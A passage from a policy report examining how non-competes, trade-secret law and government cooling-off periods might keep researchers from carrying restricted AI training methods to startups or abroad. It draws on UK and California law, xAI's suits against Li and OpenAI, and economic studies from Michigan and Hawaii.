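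On 9 October 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced that the government would legislate on non-compete clauses. He said some companies had gone "too far" (James, *Non-compete clauses which 'trap' workers to be prevented under new law*, 2026). Founders of several startups had recently complained to the government about non-competes, long notice periods and enforced garden leave. In the Budget of 28 October, the government said the reform would cover the whole economy, but it had still not chosen between a ban, a cap and a threshold (A&O Shearman, *Budget 2026*, 2026). It promised another consultation and a detailed position in early 2027. The change needs a new Act of Parliament, so the existing law still applies (VWV, *What The 2026 Budget Means For Employers*, 2026).

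The legislation may never pass. Ministers abandoned an inquiry that began in 2016, and a promised three-month cap on non-competes lapsed with the 2024 election (Mondaq, *Government Announces Reform To Non-competes In Employment Contracts*, 2026). Some employers responded to the proposed cap by lengthening notice periods and using more garden leave. Ward-Brennan, in *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory* (2026), expects firms to do this again. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *PM Announces Plans To Restrict The Use Of Non-competes* (2026), suggests that the government might therefore cap notice periods too. The firm also notes that Burnham objected to people being "held back and unpaid", which may mean the government is considering compulsory pay instead of abolition.

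A ban below a salary threshold would leave most of DeepMind's researchers bound by non-competes, while a three-month cap would release them when the founder's tenfold saving was still about 7.4-fold. The department writes in its paper that it hears non-competes hold back innovation in technology and AI, so a later government that wanted departing AI researchers to wait would have to exempt them from a reform designed partly for their benefit. The Budget documents leave some room for such an exemption. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *No Further Details Of Non-compete Reform Proposals Included In Budget* (2026) quotes a promise to support "both the dynamism of the UK economy and protection of intellectual property".

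### The federal position in the United States

In April 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, voted 3–2 for a rule that would have banned most non-competes nationwide. The law firm White & Case's *Global Non-Compete Resource Center (NCRC)* reports that a federal court set the rule aside on 20 August 2024, about two weeks before it would have taken effect, and that the FTC dropped its appeals in September 2025. State law therefore decides whether most non-competes are enforceable.

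The FTC still acts against individual employers under its general power to prevent unfair competition. On 4 September 2025 it brought a case against a pet cremation company that had barred almost all of its staff, including hourly workers, from working in the industry for a year after leaving. The proposed settlement would let the company keep non-competes for directors, officers and senior employees who received shares. Many AI researchers are senior and hold shares, so their non-competes would be allowed if the FTC applied the same exception to AI companies. The Workforce Mobility Act, a bill that Congress has not passed, would ban non-competes in almost all circumstances.

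### California's ban

Many leading American developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have their headquarters in California. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code voids any contract that restrains someone from "engaging in a lawful profession, trade, or business", unless the same chapter provides an exception. Griswold notes that California has refused to enforce non-competes since 1872. An employer there can't enforce a non-compete by showing that it is short or protects a legitimate interest.

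*Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008) settled how strictly courts should read the section. Raymond Edwards, a tax manager at the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, had agreed that for 18 months after leaving he would not do the same kind of work for clients he had recently served, and that for a year he would not solicit his office's clients. He could still practise as an accountant for everyone else. Some federal courts had been enforcing such restraints because they closed off only a small part of a market. The California Supreme Court rejected that exception and held the terms invalid. Under this reasoning, a clause that barred the founder from working on training efficiency for six months but allowed him to do any other AI research would be void, even though an English court might well uphold it.

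The court did not rule on Edwards's separate promise not to recruit Andersen's staff. In *AMN Healthcare v. Aya Healthcare Services* (2018), a state appeal court refused to enforce such a promise against former recruiters. A developer in California would therefore be unwise to rely on such a promise to keep the founder from hiring his old team.

The main exception is for the sale of a business. Under section 16601, a person who sells the goodwill of a business, or an owner who sells all of their shares in it, may promise the buyer not to compete in the area where the business operated. Otherwise, the seller could take the buyer's money and open a competing company next door. A licensed developer could bind the founder this way if it bought his startup. Similar exceptions cover people who leave partnerships and limited liability companies. Giving an employee shares does not automatically create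 an exception. In *Bosley Medical Group v. Abramson* (1984), an appeal court refused to apply section 16601 because an employer had made a doctor buy shares to get around the ban.

Until 2024, an employer risked little by putting a void clause in a contract, and some employees would obey it, not knowing it was void. Two statutes changed this on 1 January 2024. Section 16600.1 makes it unlawful to include a void non-compete in an employment contract. It also gave employers until 14 February 2024 to tell affected staff, including people who had left after the start of 2022, that their clauses were void. Section 16600.5 lets employees and former employees sue an employer that signs or tries to enforce a void non-compete, and recover their legal fees if they win.

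Section 16600.5 also applies wherever and whenever the parties signed the contract, even if the whole job was outside California. A DeepMind researcher who moved from London to San Francisco could rely on it in a California court, and TechSpot reports that some DeepMind staff had considered moving there for this reason. But the section does not bind courts outside California. In *DraftKings v. Hermalyn* (2024), an executive left DraftKings, a betting company based in Massachusetts, and moved from New Jersey to California to join a rival. A federal appeals court applied Massachusetts law and upheld an order that barred him from competing anywhere in the United States, including California. The researcher from London could face a similar order from an English court, which would matter more if she had property in England or planned to return.

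### Secrets after the job ends

A California employer can still make staff promise to keep its information confidential, and can sue if they take or use its trade secrets. A *trade secret* is information that is valuable because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The founder's formula and its four settings would probably qualify, but his general skill as a researcher would not. Anyone who discovered the formula independently could use it.

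A confidentiality clause can be so broad that an employee cannot work in the field without breaking it. In *Brown v. TGS Management* (2020), a trading firm had defined confidential information to include almost anything usable in securities trading. A California appeal court held that the clause was in effect a non-compete and therefore void. A clause covering everything the founder knew about "improving AI training" would probably fail for the same reason.

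In *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995), a federal appeal court applying Illinois law held that a court may block an employee from taking a new job if he could not avoid using what he remembers from the old one. This is the doctrine of *inevitable disclosure*. William Redmond, a PepsiCo general manager who knew the company's pricing, marketing and distribution plans for the coming year, had accepted a job at Quaker, which sold competing drinks. He had signed a confidentiality agreement but no non-compete. The court concluded that he would inevitably rely on PepsiCo's plans when he made decisions for Quaker, and upheld an order that kept him out of the job for about five months. The judges also doubted Redmond's honesty because he had misled PepsiCo about the offer, so the case may not help an employer whose researcher leaves openly.

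*Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002) had similar facts, but a California appeal court reached the opposite result. Douglas Whyte, a sales executive who knew Schlage's terms with a large retailer, left for a competitor. He had signed a confidentiality agreement but no non-compete. The court refused to presume that he would disclose what he knew. It reasoned that inevitable disclosure gives the employer, after the employee has left, a non-compete he never agreed to. California courts can still order a former employee not to disclose secrets, and can act on evidence that he is about to, but his knowledge and new job are not enough by themselves.

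The case for inevitable disclosure would in one way have been stronger if Redmond had been a researcher. A manager's plans for next year lose most of their value when the year ends, but a researcher who knows that a method fails can hardly avoid using that knowledge. The doctrine would then cover nearly every experienced researcher in the field.

Congress took a position close to California's when it passed the Defend Trade Secrets Act in 2016. The Act lets the owner of a trade secret sue in federal court, which can prohibit threatened as well as actual misuse. But an injunction may not prevent a person from entering into an employment relationship. Any conditions on the new job must rest on evidence of threatened misuse, "not merely on the information the person knows", and the order may not conflict with a state law against restraints on lawful work. Under the Act, a court could order the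 founder not to use the old settings and have someone check his code, but it could not forbid him to found the company just because he remembered those settings.

### xAI's suits against Li and OpenAI

Elon Musk's AI company xAI tested these limits in two cases before the same federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin. In August 2025 it sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer who intended to join OpenAI. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) alleged breach of confidentiality agreements, theft of trade secrets under federal law, unlawful computer access and fraud, none of which depended on a non-compete. According to heise online's *No plausible claim*, xAI alleged that Li had admitted taking its entire source code.

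Lin granted a temporary restraining order on 2 September 2025. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) required Li to hand over his devices and accounts for up to 14 days so that examiners could find and delete xAI's files. It also barred him from any role in generative AI at OpenAI or another competitor and from discussing the subject with their staff until xAI confirmed the deletion.

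This came close to a non-compete for someone who works in generative AI, and it gave xAI some control over how long the restriction lasted. But the restriction on his work applied only until the files were gone, after which he could have joined OpenAI with everything he remembered. The order was due to expire on 7 October 2025 unless the parties agreed to extend it or the court found good cause. It appears to be the latest published ruling on whether Li may work for a competitor. Li also objected to parts of it under the Fifth Amendment, which protects people from being forced to incriminate themselves. Other employers may face the same obstacle, because copying trade secrets can be a crime and the person who knows where the copies are can sometimes refuse to say.

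xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of poaching staff and encouraging them to bring secrets. Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 with permission to amend. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) reports that Lin wrote that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI" but only to eight employees who had left for OpenAI at around the same time. According to Courthouse News, two of them kept work chats on their own devices, one tried and failed to open an internal document on data centres after starting at OpenAI, and xAI did not claim that two others had taken anything. Lin thought xAI might have claims against a couple of the individuals.

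xAI amended its complaint, and on 15 June 2026 Lin dismissed it again. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026), she found that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to misuse its secrets. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* adds that, in her view, asking a new hire about past work is a routine part of hiring and does not amount to encouraging theft. This time she did not allow xAI to amend.

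The case ended before xAI had to prove that OpenAI had used anything. In *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, the law firm Beck Reed Riden expects proving use to be among the hardest issues in such disputes. A trained model does not show which method produced it, so the old employer would have to examine the rival's code and records.

Employers do win some of these cases. Mealey's *Preliminary Injunction Granted In Trade Secrets Case Between 2 AI Data Platforms* (2026) reports that another federal judge in California barred a supplier of data services to AI developers from using or disclosing information it had allegedly obtained while interviewing and hiring a competitor's employee. Either decision would pose little risk to a team that left together, took no files and answered ordinary interview questions.

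### Private promises and public prohibitions

California's ban on non-competes, section 16600, voids contracts, so it limits what an employer can demand of an employee. It does not by itself stop the California legislature from passing a law that forbids former staff of licensed developers to do restricted research for two years. The legislature wrote section 16600 and can add exceptions to it, as it did for the sale of a business. The state already restricts some work after people leave a job. Former legislators, for example, must wait at least a year before they can accept payment to lobby their old colleagues.

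Section 16600 also protects only a "lawful" profession, trade or business. If the state made restricted research illegal for everyone, a founder could not use the section to defend a company that did it.

Congress could go further and displace section 16600, California's ban on non-competes, because a valid federal law prevails over a conflicting state law. The Defend Trade Secrets Act was written to leave state bans on non-competes in place, but a later Act could override them for AI researchers. Section 16600 is an ordinary statute that either Congress or the California legislature could override, but both would still have to respect constitutional limits on restricting people's work and research.

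### If the licence required non-competes

A legislature could bar people indirectly, by requiring every licensed developer to put a two-year non-compete in its research contracts and leaving the developers to enforce it.

The legislature would have to create an exception before a California agency could impose that condition, because an agency can't override a statute. Without an exception, the agency would be telling developers to break section 16600.1 to obtain clauses that the state's courts would not enforce.

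Congress could probably override California's ban by requiring non-competes in a federal statute and making them enforceable despite any state ban. The outcome is much less certain if Congress only lets an agency attach suitable conditions to licences and the agency chooses non-competes. Developers could argue that they cannot obey both the licence and California law, which is a recognised reason for federal law to prevail. A departing researcher would reply that Congress never clearly allowed the agency to override state employment law, and courts are often reluctant to assume that it did. A requirement to use non-competes "where state law permits" would avoid this dispute but have no effect in California.

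Any of these versions would also be hard to apply to existing staff, who would have to agree to the new clause. Those planning to leave would have the most reason to refuse. A developer could dismiss them, but they could then start work elsewhere without being bound by the clause.

A more basic problem is that the employer can waive a non-compete or choose not to enforce it. Even if California had let Google hold Jeff Dean to a non-compete, Google would have had no reason to enforce it against Discovery Loop, in which it had invested. A licensed developer that could no longer pursue a method itself might gladly release the founder in return for a stake in his startup. It could also release people in a settlement, or because suing a popular former colleague would upset the remaining staff.

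The research limit could weaken a developer's case for enforcing a non-compete. Courts usually require an employer to show that it needs the restraint to protect its own business. If the rule forbade the developer to do the research or use the results, a judge might reasonably ask what business the non-compete protected. The developer could answer that the method was still a secret, which it might use if the rule ended or sell to someone abroad. It normally could not justify the non-compete by pointing to the research's danger to the public, because that is the government's concern.

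The licence could forbid developers to waive the clause without official consent, and the statute could let the government enforce it. That would deal with waiver, but the government would then be deciding who may work where through a contract between two other parties. A direct prohibition would be clearer and could cover people who never signed the contract.

Trade-secret law has much the same weakness, since the owner normally decides whether to sue and may license the secret to anyone. The government can itself prosecute the theft of trade secrets and seek injunctions against it, but there is no theft if the developer has authorised the founder to use its method.

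### The four departures under existing law

In London, the founder's old employer could probably delay him for six to twelve months. In San Francisco, he could start the day after he resigned, provided he took no files and did not use the employer's secrets. The value of a delay depends on how quickly his startup would have become productive. Suppose it would have caused leakage of 2% in its first year, 8% in its second and 20% in its third, a total of 30% of a year's work. If he had to wait a year, the startup would complete only its first two years in the same period, and the total would fall to 10%. If leakage had been a steady 10% a year, the same wait would reduce the total only from 30% to 20%. In either case, he would still have a startup at the end of the three years, and the research would continue.

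The academic is harder to stop with a non-compete, even in London, because universities do not usually compete with AI companies. An employer could name universities in the clause, but it would have to convince a court that the restriction was necessary when a confidentiality agreement already barred her from publishing its methods. That agreement protects the employer better against her than against the founder, because the employer can read her published papers. But winning a lawsuit could not make the method secret again. If she reached a similar result through new experiments, the employer would also have to show that she had started from its secret.

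A non-compete that is valid in England may do little to stop a researcher from joining an employer in a country whose courts ignore it, although an English court could act against him if he returned or had assets in England. Moving abroad would protect him less if he took secret files from the United States, because the Defend Trade Secrets Act can apply abroad if the person who misuses a secret is an American citizen or permanent resident, or if an act that furthered the misuse took place in the United States. His old employer would still need evidence from the foreign company and a way to collect on a judgment. If he took only his skill, neither the Act nor California law would stop him from taking the job.

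The evaluator is unlikely to be working for a competitor, but a clause that barred her from "any organisation engaged in AI" might deter her from taking the job. Other terms could restrict what she says. Some DeepMind contracts in Britain forbid former staff from ever criticising the company. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that dozens of employees joined a discussion of the clause after two researchers who had resigned drew attention to it in October 2026. A Google executive then told staff that the company would not enforce it against people who left, and Google removed the post-employment restriction from new contracts but not from existing ones.

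British law voids such a term where it would prevent a protected disclosure, such as a report of a crime or a danger to health and safety. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act protects someone who reveals a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. Neither clearly covers the evaluator if she tells a newspaper that her old employer tests its models badly. She would have to decide whether what she knew was a trade secret, a protected disclosure or just embarrassing to the company, which could outspend her on lawyers if it disagreed.

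## What non-compete laws did to job moves and new firms

When a state starts or stops enforcing non-competes, economists can measure what happens to job moves and new companies. Their results give some idea of how much leakage a restriction on jobs might prevent, although they all concern clauses that employers chose to use rather than a government's attempt to stop research.

### Silicon Valley and Route 128

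Gilson (1999), in *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts*, argued that non-compete law helped to make Silicon Valley different from Route 128, the technology district around Boston. Massachusetts enforced non-competes, which discouraged engineers from moving, while California did not, so people moved quickly between employers and into startups.

The two regions differ in many ways besides employment law. The San Francisco Fed describes a rival explanation, that executives around Boston were more traditional and Californians more open-minded, but notes that this doesn't explain why the cultures differed. A later study by Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer, discussed in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2008), used monthly survey data from the 20 largest metropolitan areas. It found that computer workers in California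 changed employers more often than those elsewhere, but the three economists warned that they could not rule out local culture as the cause. Barnett and Sichelman reject Gilson's explanation outright in *The Case for Noncompetes* (2020).

If culture explains most of the difference, making AI researchers in San Francisco sign enforceable non-competes might change their behaviour less than Gilson's account suggests. Comparing two regions can't settle this, but a state that changes its law while others keep theirs provides better evidence.

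### Michigan starts to enforce non-competes

Michigan had banned non-competes since 1905. In March 1985 its legislature passed an antitrust reform that repealed the ban, apparently by accident. Non-competes do not appear as a reason for the bill in more than 20 pages of legislative analysis, and two Michigan lawyers told Marx, Strumsky and Fleming that the change had surprised the profession. The repeal is useful to economists because legislators were not responding to a trend in job moves.

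Marx, Strumsky and Fleming identified job changes from patents, which usually name the inventor's employer. They followed 98,468 inventors who, before the reform, had patented in Michigan or in one of ten states that did not enforce non-competes, and compared how the rate of job changes within each state changed afterwards. Outside the car industry, the rate in Michigan fell 19.8% relative to the other states. *Locked In?* (Balasubramanian, Chang and colleagues, 2022) cites 15.4%, from the version of the study published in 2009.

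Michigan fell behind because job changes became more common in the other states, while the number of moves in Michigan did not drop. Patent records also omit people who don't patent and any job held between two patents, and they do not show whether a person resigned or lost the job.

Barnett and Sichelman object that the main studies misread state law, and an opinion piece in The Hill that presents their critique includes the Michigan research among those studies. If Michigan's courts applied the old statute less strictly before 1985 than its text suggests, or were less willing to enforce non-competes afterwards, the legal change was smaller than the study assumed. The effect of a full switch would then be larger than 19.8%, if the reform caused the difference at all.

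Non-competes reduced job moves most among specialists. The rate of moving fell by a further 12.4% for each standard deviation by which an inventor's patents were more concentrated in a few technical fields. Unlike a programmer with general skills, a speech-recognition scientist mostly can't find work outside her employer's industry. The same is true of the founder in case (a), whose skill is in training large models.

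*Regional Technological Dynamism and Noncompete Clauses* (2016) also used the Michigan reform. It reports that technical workers in the state became more likely to switch industry and that those who switched earned less, which suggests that their old skills were less useful in the new job. A government that restricted research might welcome this outcome. A specialist in training efficiency who took a job in logistics software would no longer contribute to the restricted work, though she would earn less.

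The restriction also seems to have weakened with time. Louis Rabaut, one of the two lawyers, rated the enforceability of non-competes in Michigan at 1 out of 10 before the reform and 8 just after it. He said it later fell to between 4 and 6 because judges "got sick of noncompetes". Employers also became somewhat less keen on non-competes when they found that the clauses kept them from hiring other companies' staff.

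### Inventors who left the state

An inventor in Michigan could avoid a non-compete by taking a job in a state whose courts would not enforce it. Marx, Singh and Fleming (2015), in *Regional disadvantage?*, looked for such moves among inventors active before 1985. Before the reform, 0.24% of Michigan inventors' patents showed that the inventor had changed employers and moved to one of the ten states that did not enforce non-competes. After the reform, 0.32% did. Among inventors in those ten states, the share who moved to another of them fell from 0.20% to 0.13%. Relative to this trend, the chance of leaving Michigan for such a state doubled.

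Marx, Singh and Fleming tested this result by pretending that Ohio had changed its law and by moving the date of the reform a year in either direction, and found no similar pattern in either case. They also found that employers did not transfer more staff from Michigan to their offices elsewhere, which fits the explanation because a non-compete does not restrict someone who stays with the same company. Moves from Michigan to states that enforced non-competes became less common, so the reform seems to have changed where people went as well as whether they left.

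However, the comparison included few moves of this kind. About 0.2% of its 23,351 patents indicated one, which implies roughly 50 moves. About half of the estimated effect comes from the fall in the other ten states rather than the rise in Michigan. Most people who left Michigan were not avoiding a non-compete, since about four-fifths of the 1,527 departures recorded between 1975 and 2005 were to states that enforced them.

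Inventors with many collaborators were the most likely to leave. Among those with more co-inventors than the median, the share of patents that showed a move from Michigan to a non-enforcing state rose from 0.21% to 0.51%, while among the rest it fell slightly. Marx and colleagues suggest that well-connected people hear about more jobs and receive more offers. They also report a stronger effect among inventors with highly cited patents, but the evidence is weaker. In Michigan, the rate for these inventors rose only from 0.27% to 0.31%, and most of the contrast with other states came from a sharp drop in California and Connecticut. Leaving out those two states reduced the relative increase for highly cited inventors from 187% to 76%, still more than the 25% for less cited ones.

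A hiring employer can also get around a non-compete by offering the job in another state. Marx, Singh and Fleming met an engineer at an internet-search company in New York who had accepted an offer from a competitor's nearby office. When his old employer threatened to sue, the competitor offered to hire him at its California office instead. He said the non-compete was "the only reason I'm working in California today".

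If California alone restricted AI research, a researcher could avoid the rule as that engineer did, by working in Seattle or Austin. Avoiding a national rule would mean moving abroad, which is harder, so the Michigan figures probably overstate how many people it would drive away. But the few who did go abroad might well be the best connected, which would help them recruit colleagues.

### Hawaii's ban and an experiment with recruiters

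Hawaii changed its law in the opposite direction, banning non-competes in new contracts at technology businesses from 1 July 2015. It did so partly because its legislature believed that the clauses drove skilled workers away and forced spinouts to locate elsewhere. Balasubramanian and colleagues compared technology workers in Hawaii with other workers there and with technology workers in other states. Using both comparisons at once, they found that the share of technology workers who left a job in a given quarter rose by about one percentage point from 9.1%, an increase of 11%. Monthly pay rose by 4.2% for new hires and by 0.7% for all technology workers.

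Both effects were smaller after the first year. The increase in departures fell from about 12% to 7%, and the increase in new hires' pay fell from 5.5% to 1.7%. The data count every job that ended, including those of people who stopped working, and the ban also covered promises not to solicit, so we can't isolate the effect of non-competes. The evidence comes from one small state, and the ban did not free people who had already signed, which would make the measured effect smaller than that of a complete ban.

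Balasubramanian and colleagues therefore also studied careers in 30 states between 1991 and 2008. Eight years after starting a job, technology workers in a state with average enforcement of non-competes had held 8% fewer jobs and earned 4.6% less in total than similar workers in a state that didn't enforce them. Workers who started in stricter states were more likely to move to another state within the same industry, as the Michigan inventors had been.

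If a government barred researchers from leaving for competitors, licensed developers could pay them less. The developers would then have a financial reason to support the rule, whatever they thought of the danger.

All of these studies depend on finding comparable workers under different laws. In *Clause and Effect*, Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr avoided this by assigning non-competes at random. They worked with two finance firms that made about 14,000 job offers to freelance recruiters on short-term contracts. Removing the non-compete increased moves between the two competing firms by 36–52%. It produced no detectable leakage of secrets, and the experiment was large enough to rule out even small effects.

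The last result is weak evidence that a government could rely on secrecy duties alone. Every contract in the experiment included a non-disclosure agreement, but a freelance recruiter on a short contract is unlikely to know anything as valuable as a method that cuts the cost of training a model by nine-tenths. Many workers also did not notice their non-compete until the firm wrote to them after they had left, whereas a public rule would get far more attention.

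### Fewer and stronger spinouts

*Enforcing Covenants Not to Compete* (Starr, Balasubramanian and Sakakibara, 2014) used records matching employees to employers in 30 states to study spinouts in the same industry as the founder's old employer, where a non-compete matters most. It compared these spinouts with other new companies and with law firms, because no state enforces non-competes against departing lawyers. States with stricter enforcement had fewer spinouts within an industry, but those spinouts were larger and more likely to survive their early years.

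Maryland Smith Research's *How Noncompete Clauses Can Backfire* (2017) describes the published version, which covered 5.5 million companies founded between 1990 and 2008. Founders of the spinouts in strict states had also earned more in their previous jobs. "The best spinouts are still created in states that vigorously enforce noncompetes," Starr says. He explains that the threat of a lawsuit discourages people with little money or experience, while proven leaders can take the risk.

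A restriction that stops mostly weak startups can raise the average without making any company stronger. Suppose ten teams would leave licensed developers to continue restricted research. Two strong teams would each do 30 units of work a year and eight weak ones would each do 5, for a total of 100. If a restriction stopped six of the weak teams, the number of startups would fall by 60%, but the total work would fall by only 30%. The average startup would do 17.5 units instead of 10. The strong teams might even grow, since people who would have joined the weak ones could apply to them instead.

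The study compares states whose laws changed little, so something else about strict states could explain part of the pattern. Babina and Howell, for example, found that corporate research led to as many departures to startups in strict states as elsewhere. But the explanation fits AI well, because the best-funded neolabs could pay for many lawyers. Large companies sue departing staff more often, and spinouts in strict states tend to come from smaller companies, which suggests that licensed developers might deter more people than an average employer does.

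### What the estimates would mean for leakage

In an earlier example, 50 of the 150 most important researchers left and all continued the restricted work at 30% of their previous productivity, so leakage was 10%. The table applies three of the estimates to those 50 people. The estimates for Hawaii and the recruiters are increases after non-competes disappeared, so the table converts them into the reductions the non-competes had caused.

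| Evidence | Reduction in moves | Researchers who still leave | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaii's technology workers | 10% | 45 | 9.0% |
| Michigan's inventors | 20% | 40 | 8.0% |
| Freelance recruiters | 26–34% | 33–37 | 6.6–7.4% |

Even under the largest estimate, about two-thirds of the leakage would remain. These figures also assume that the people who stay are as productive as the people who leave. If ten of the 50 would do half of the outside work, and a restriction like Michigan's kept ten of the other 40 from leaving, leakage would fall only from 10% to 8.75%.

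Reducing leakage from 10% to 8% might still be worthwhile if the restriction had few drawbacks. Assuming progress depends on the square root of effort, the reduction would mean waiting about 15 years, instead of 13, before a training run at MIRI's lower threshold could match an original 10^24 FLOP run.

### Differences between a non-compete and a public ban

A government ban could deter far more people than the table suggests. Employers could waive the clauses in these studies, but a ban would cover everyone in the same position. It could also carry criminal penalties, and the threat of prison might deter someone who would risk a civil suit with an investor's backing.

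AI researchers also have more ways to resist these limits. The studies cover ordinary inventors, technology workers and recruiters. The people who matter most for leakage may be a few thousand highly paid specialists whom competitors are eager to hire and foreign governments might welcome. An average effect on 98,468 inventors is a poor guide to the behavior of 150 people at the top of one field. If ten of them moved abroad together, the outcome could differ greatly from the average.

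A non-compete makes leaving less attractive but does not change the work of those who stay. An engineer in Michigan who turned down a job offer in 1986 could continue the same research for the same employer. Under a research rule that binds AI companies, a researcher whose work was restricted would have to stop that work if she stayed, so she would have a stronger reason to leave than anyone in these studies. The studies therefore cannot show how well a limit on later jobs would keep such researchers from leaving.

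Studies of non-compete laws also count job moves and new companies without recording what people worked on. They would count someone who left a licensed developer to study battery chemistry as a departure, but not someone who stayed and sent ideas to a friend's startup.

### Lost innovation

Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei (2023), in *Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements*, used changes in state law to study patents. When non-competes became easier to enforce, companies invested more in research, but inventors produced fewer patents. Johnson et al. argue that the drop in patents reflects a real loss of innovation. Inventors also changed jobs less often and people founded fewer companies, and the evidence suggests that knowledge spread more slowly as a result.

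Recent work largely agrees that enforcing non-competes lowers pay. *The Labor Market Effects of Legal Restrictions on Worker Mobility* (Johnson, Lavetti and Lipsitz, 2025) found that stricter enforcement reduces earnings and job moves, and also affects workers across state borders. Starr, in a 2026 review for the Journal of Economic Perspectives, concludes from recent studies that non-competes and their enforcement reduce wages, innovation and entrepreneurship, and that less restrictive contract terms often seem to protect employers well enough.

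Barnett and Sichelman dispute that the best-known earlier studies establish non-competes as a cause of fewer job moves or less innovation. If non-competes do not reduce job moves, they harm the economy less than critics believe, but they would also do little to help a government prevent leakage.

People who value mobility see the lost patents as a harm, and for most industries that seems right. Someone who wants slower progress in AI capabilities could read the same result as evidence that the restriction would work, since fewer people would combine what they learned at different companies. That person would be less pleased by the increase in company research. Baslandze, who has modelled how spinouts affect economic growth, notes that departures can weaken an employer's incentive to innovate, because they reduce what it gains from its own research. If staff could not leave, that incentive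 would be stronger. A limit on restricted research would stop a licensed developer from acting on the incentive in the restricted area, but not in others, such as designing products or building larger data centres.

A restriction on jobs would also slow work that almost everyone wants. A researcher who learned to detect deception in one company's models could not take the method to a competitor, and an engineer who used AI to find and fix security flaws could not start a company to sell the service. A ban that covered only the restricted research would leave both free to do so. The ban could still hinder some safety work, because university groups that train models to study how the models fail would benefit from cheaper training methods.

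## Cooling-off periods for defence and intelligence staff

A non-compete works only if the employer wants to enforce it, but no company can waive the limits that governments set by statute on what some of their own former staff may do. A *cooling-off period* is a legal bar on certain work or contacts for a fixed time after someone leaves a post, though these bars differ widely. Most of the American rules for former defence officials concern lobbying and conflicts of interest. The rules closest to a limit on restricted research apply to former intelligence officers and military staff who want to work for foreign governments.

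### Contacts, pay and lobbying

Suppose an official at the US Department of Defense manages a missile contract for three years and then wants to join the manufacturer. The main law on such moves is section 207 of title 18 of the US Code. None of its seven restrictions stops anyone from accepting a job, according to a government summary, *18 U.S.C. § 207*. They limit what she may do in the job, mainly by forbidding her to approach the government on the manufacturer's behalf to influence a decision. That ban is permanent for the missile contract. But the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, explains in *Post-Government Employment Restrictions* (2021) that she could work on the contract behind the scenes if she shared no non-public information and had no direct contact with her old agency.

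Section 2104 of title 41 would bar her from accepting pay from the manufacturer for a year. During that year she could work for a competitor, or for a division of the same company that made something different.

Section 1045 of the 2018 defence authorisation act applies only to generals, admirals and civilians of similar rank. These people had long faced limits on contacting their old department, as the law firm Covington points out in *Revisions to the Department of Defense Revolving Door Rules* (2018). Section 1045 extended those limits to behind-the-scenes work in support of lobbying, which section 207 mostly allows.

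| | Section 207 | Section 2104 | Section 1045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Everyone who leaves the executive branch, with extra limits for senior officials | Officials with certain roles or decisions involving more than $10 million | Generals, admirals and equivalent defence civilians |
| What it forbids | Approaching the government for someone else to influence a decision | Taking pay from the contractor concerned | Lobbying on defence matters, including behind the scenes |
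| How long | For life on matters they worked on; two years on other matters under their responsibility in their last year; one year for senior officials who approach their old agency | One year | One year for one- and two-star ranks, two years for higher ranks |
| What it allows | Any job, and most behind-the-scenes help | Other employers, and divisions with different products | Any job without the lobbying |
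| Penalty | Up to one year in prison, or five if wilful, or civil penalties | Civil penalties, set by statute at up to $50,000 plus twice the pay | Apparently none of its own |

These laws exist because an official who hopes for a job may favour the company that could offer it, and a former official may use old contacts to win business at the government's expense. They do not treat the loss of expertise as a harm. GAO writes that contractors gain the knowledge and skills officials developed in government, and that the department gains better communication with its contractors. But a government that restricted AI research would see this transfer of skills as the problem.

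### Project Raven and former intelligence officers

In January 2019, Reuters reported that former American intelligence operatives had worked on Project Raven, an operation that helped the United Arab Emirates hack the phones and computers of dissidents, journalists and rival governments. They first worked through an American contractor, and some later moved to an Emirati company. In September 2021, three former operatives agreed to pay about $1.7 million between them to resolve US charges under hacking laws and export rules on defence services. Prosecutors deferred prosecution, and the men accepted a lifetime ban on American security clearances.

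There was no general bar on moving from an American intelligence agency to a foreign employer, so the charges did not rest on that move. A 2014 law only required some intelligence staff to report jobs with foreign governments for up to two years after leaving, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Former Intelligence Employees Must Report Foreign Jobs*.

Congress went further in March 2022, six months after the settlement, and again that December. Section 3073a of the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title now bars people who held designated intelligence posts from doing certain work for any foreign government for 30 months after they leave. For China, Russia, North Korea, Iran, Cuba and Syria, the bar is permanent. A wilful breach carries up to five years in prison. The Emirates are not among the six, so the section would only delay an operative who wanted to join a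 project like Raven.

The bar applies only to work that relates to national security, intelligence, the military or internal security. A former analyst could teach English at a foreign state school the week after she left. The bar also covers work for private companies that a foreign government directs, or wholly or mostly finances, so a government can't avoid it by hiring people through a contractor.

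The reason for the restriction is closer to the worry about AI researchers than anything in the lobbying laws. A statement about the implementing directive, published in Intelligence Community News' *ODNI issues IC Directive 712*, refers to foreign governments gaining "access to the experience and expertise" of former staff. Under that directive, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Requirements for Certain Employment Activities by Former Intelligence Community Employees*, agencies choosing which posts to cover must consider the level of clearance, access to specially restricted programmes, and whether that access is persistent or limited to one briefing.

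The head of the agency may waive the bar for up to five years after deciding that the waiver will not harm national security. Until December 2024, the directive allowed a waiver of the permanent bar only if refusing it would gravely damage intelligence operations, and a waiver of the 30-month bar only if it was necessary to advance national security. The 30-month period pauses during a waiver, so someone who waited ten months and then received a two-year waiver would still have 20 months to serve when it expired.

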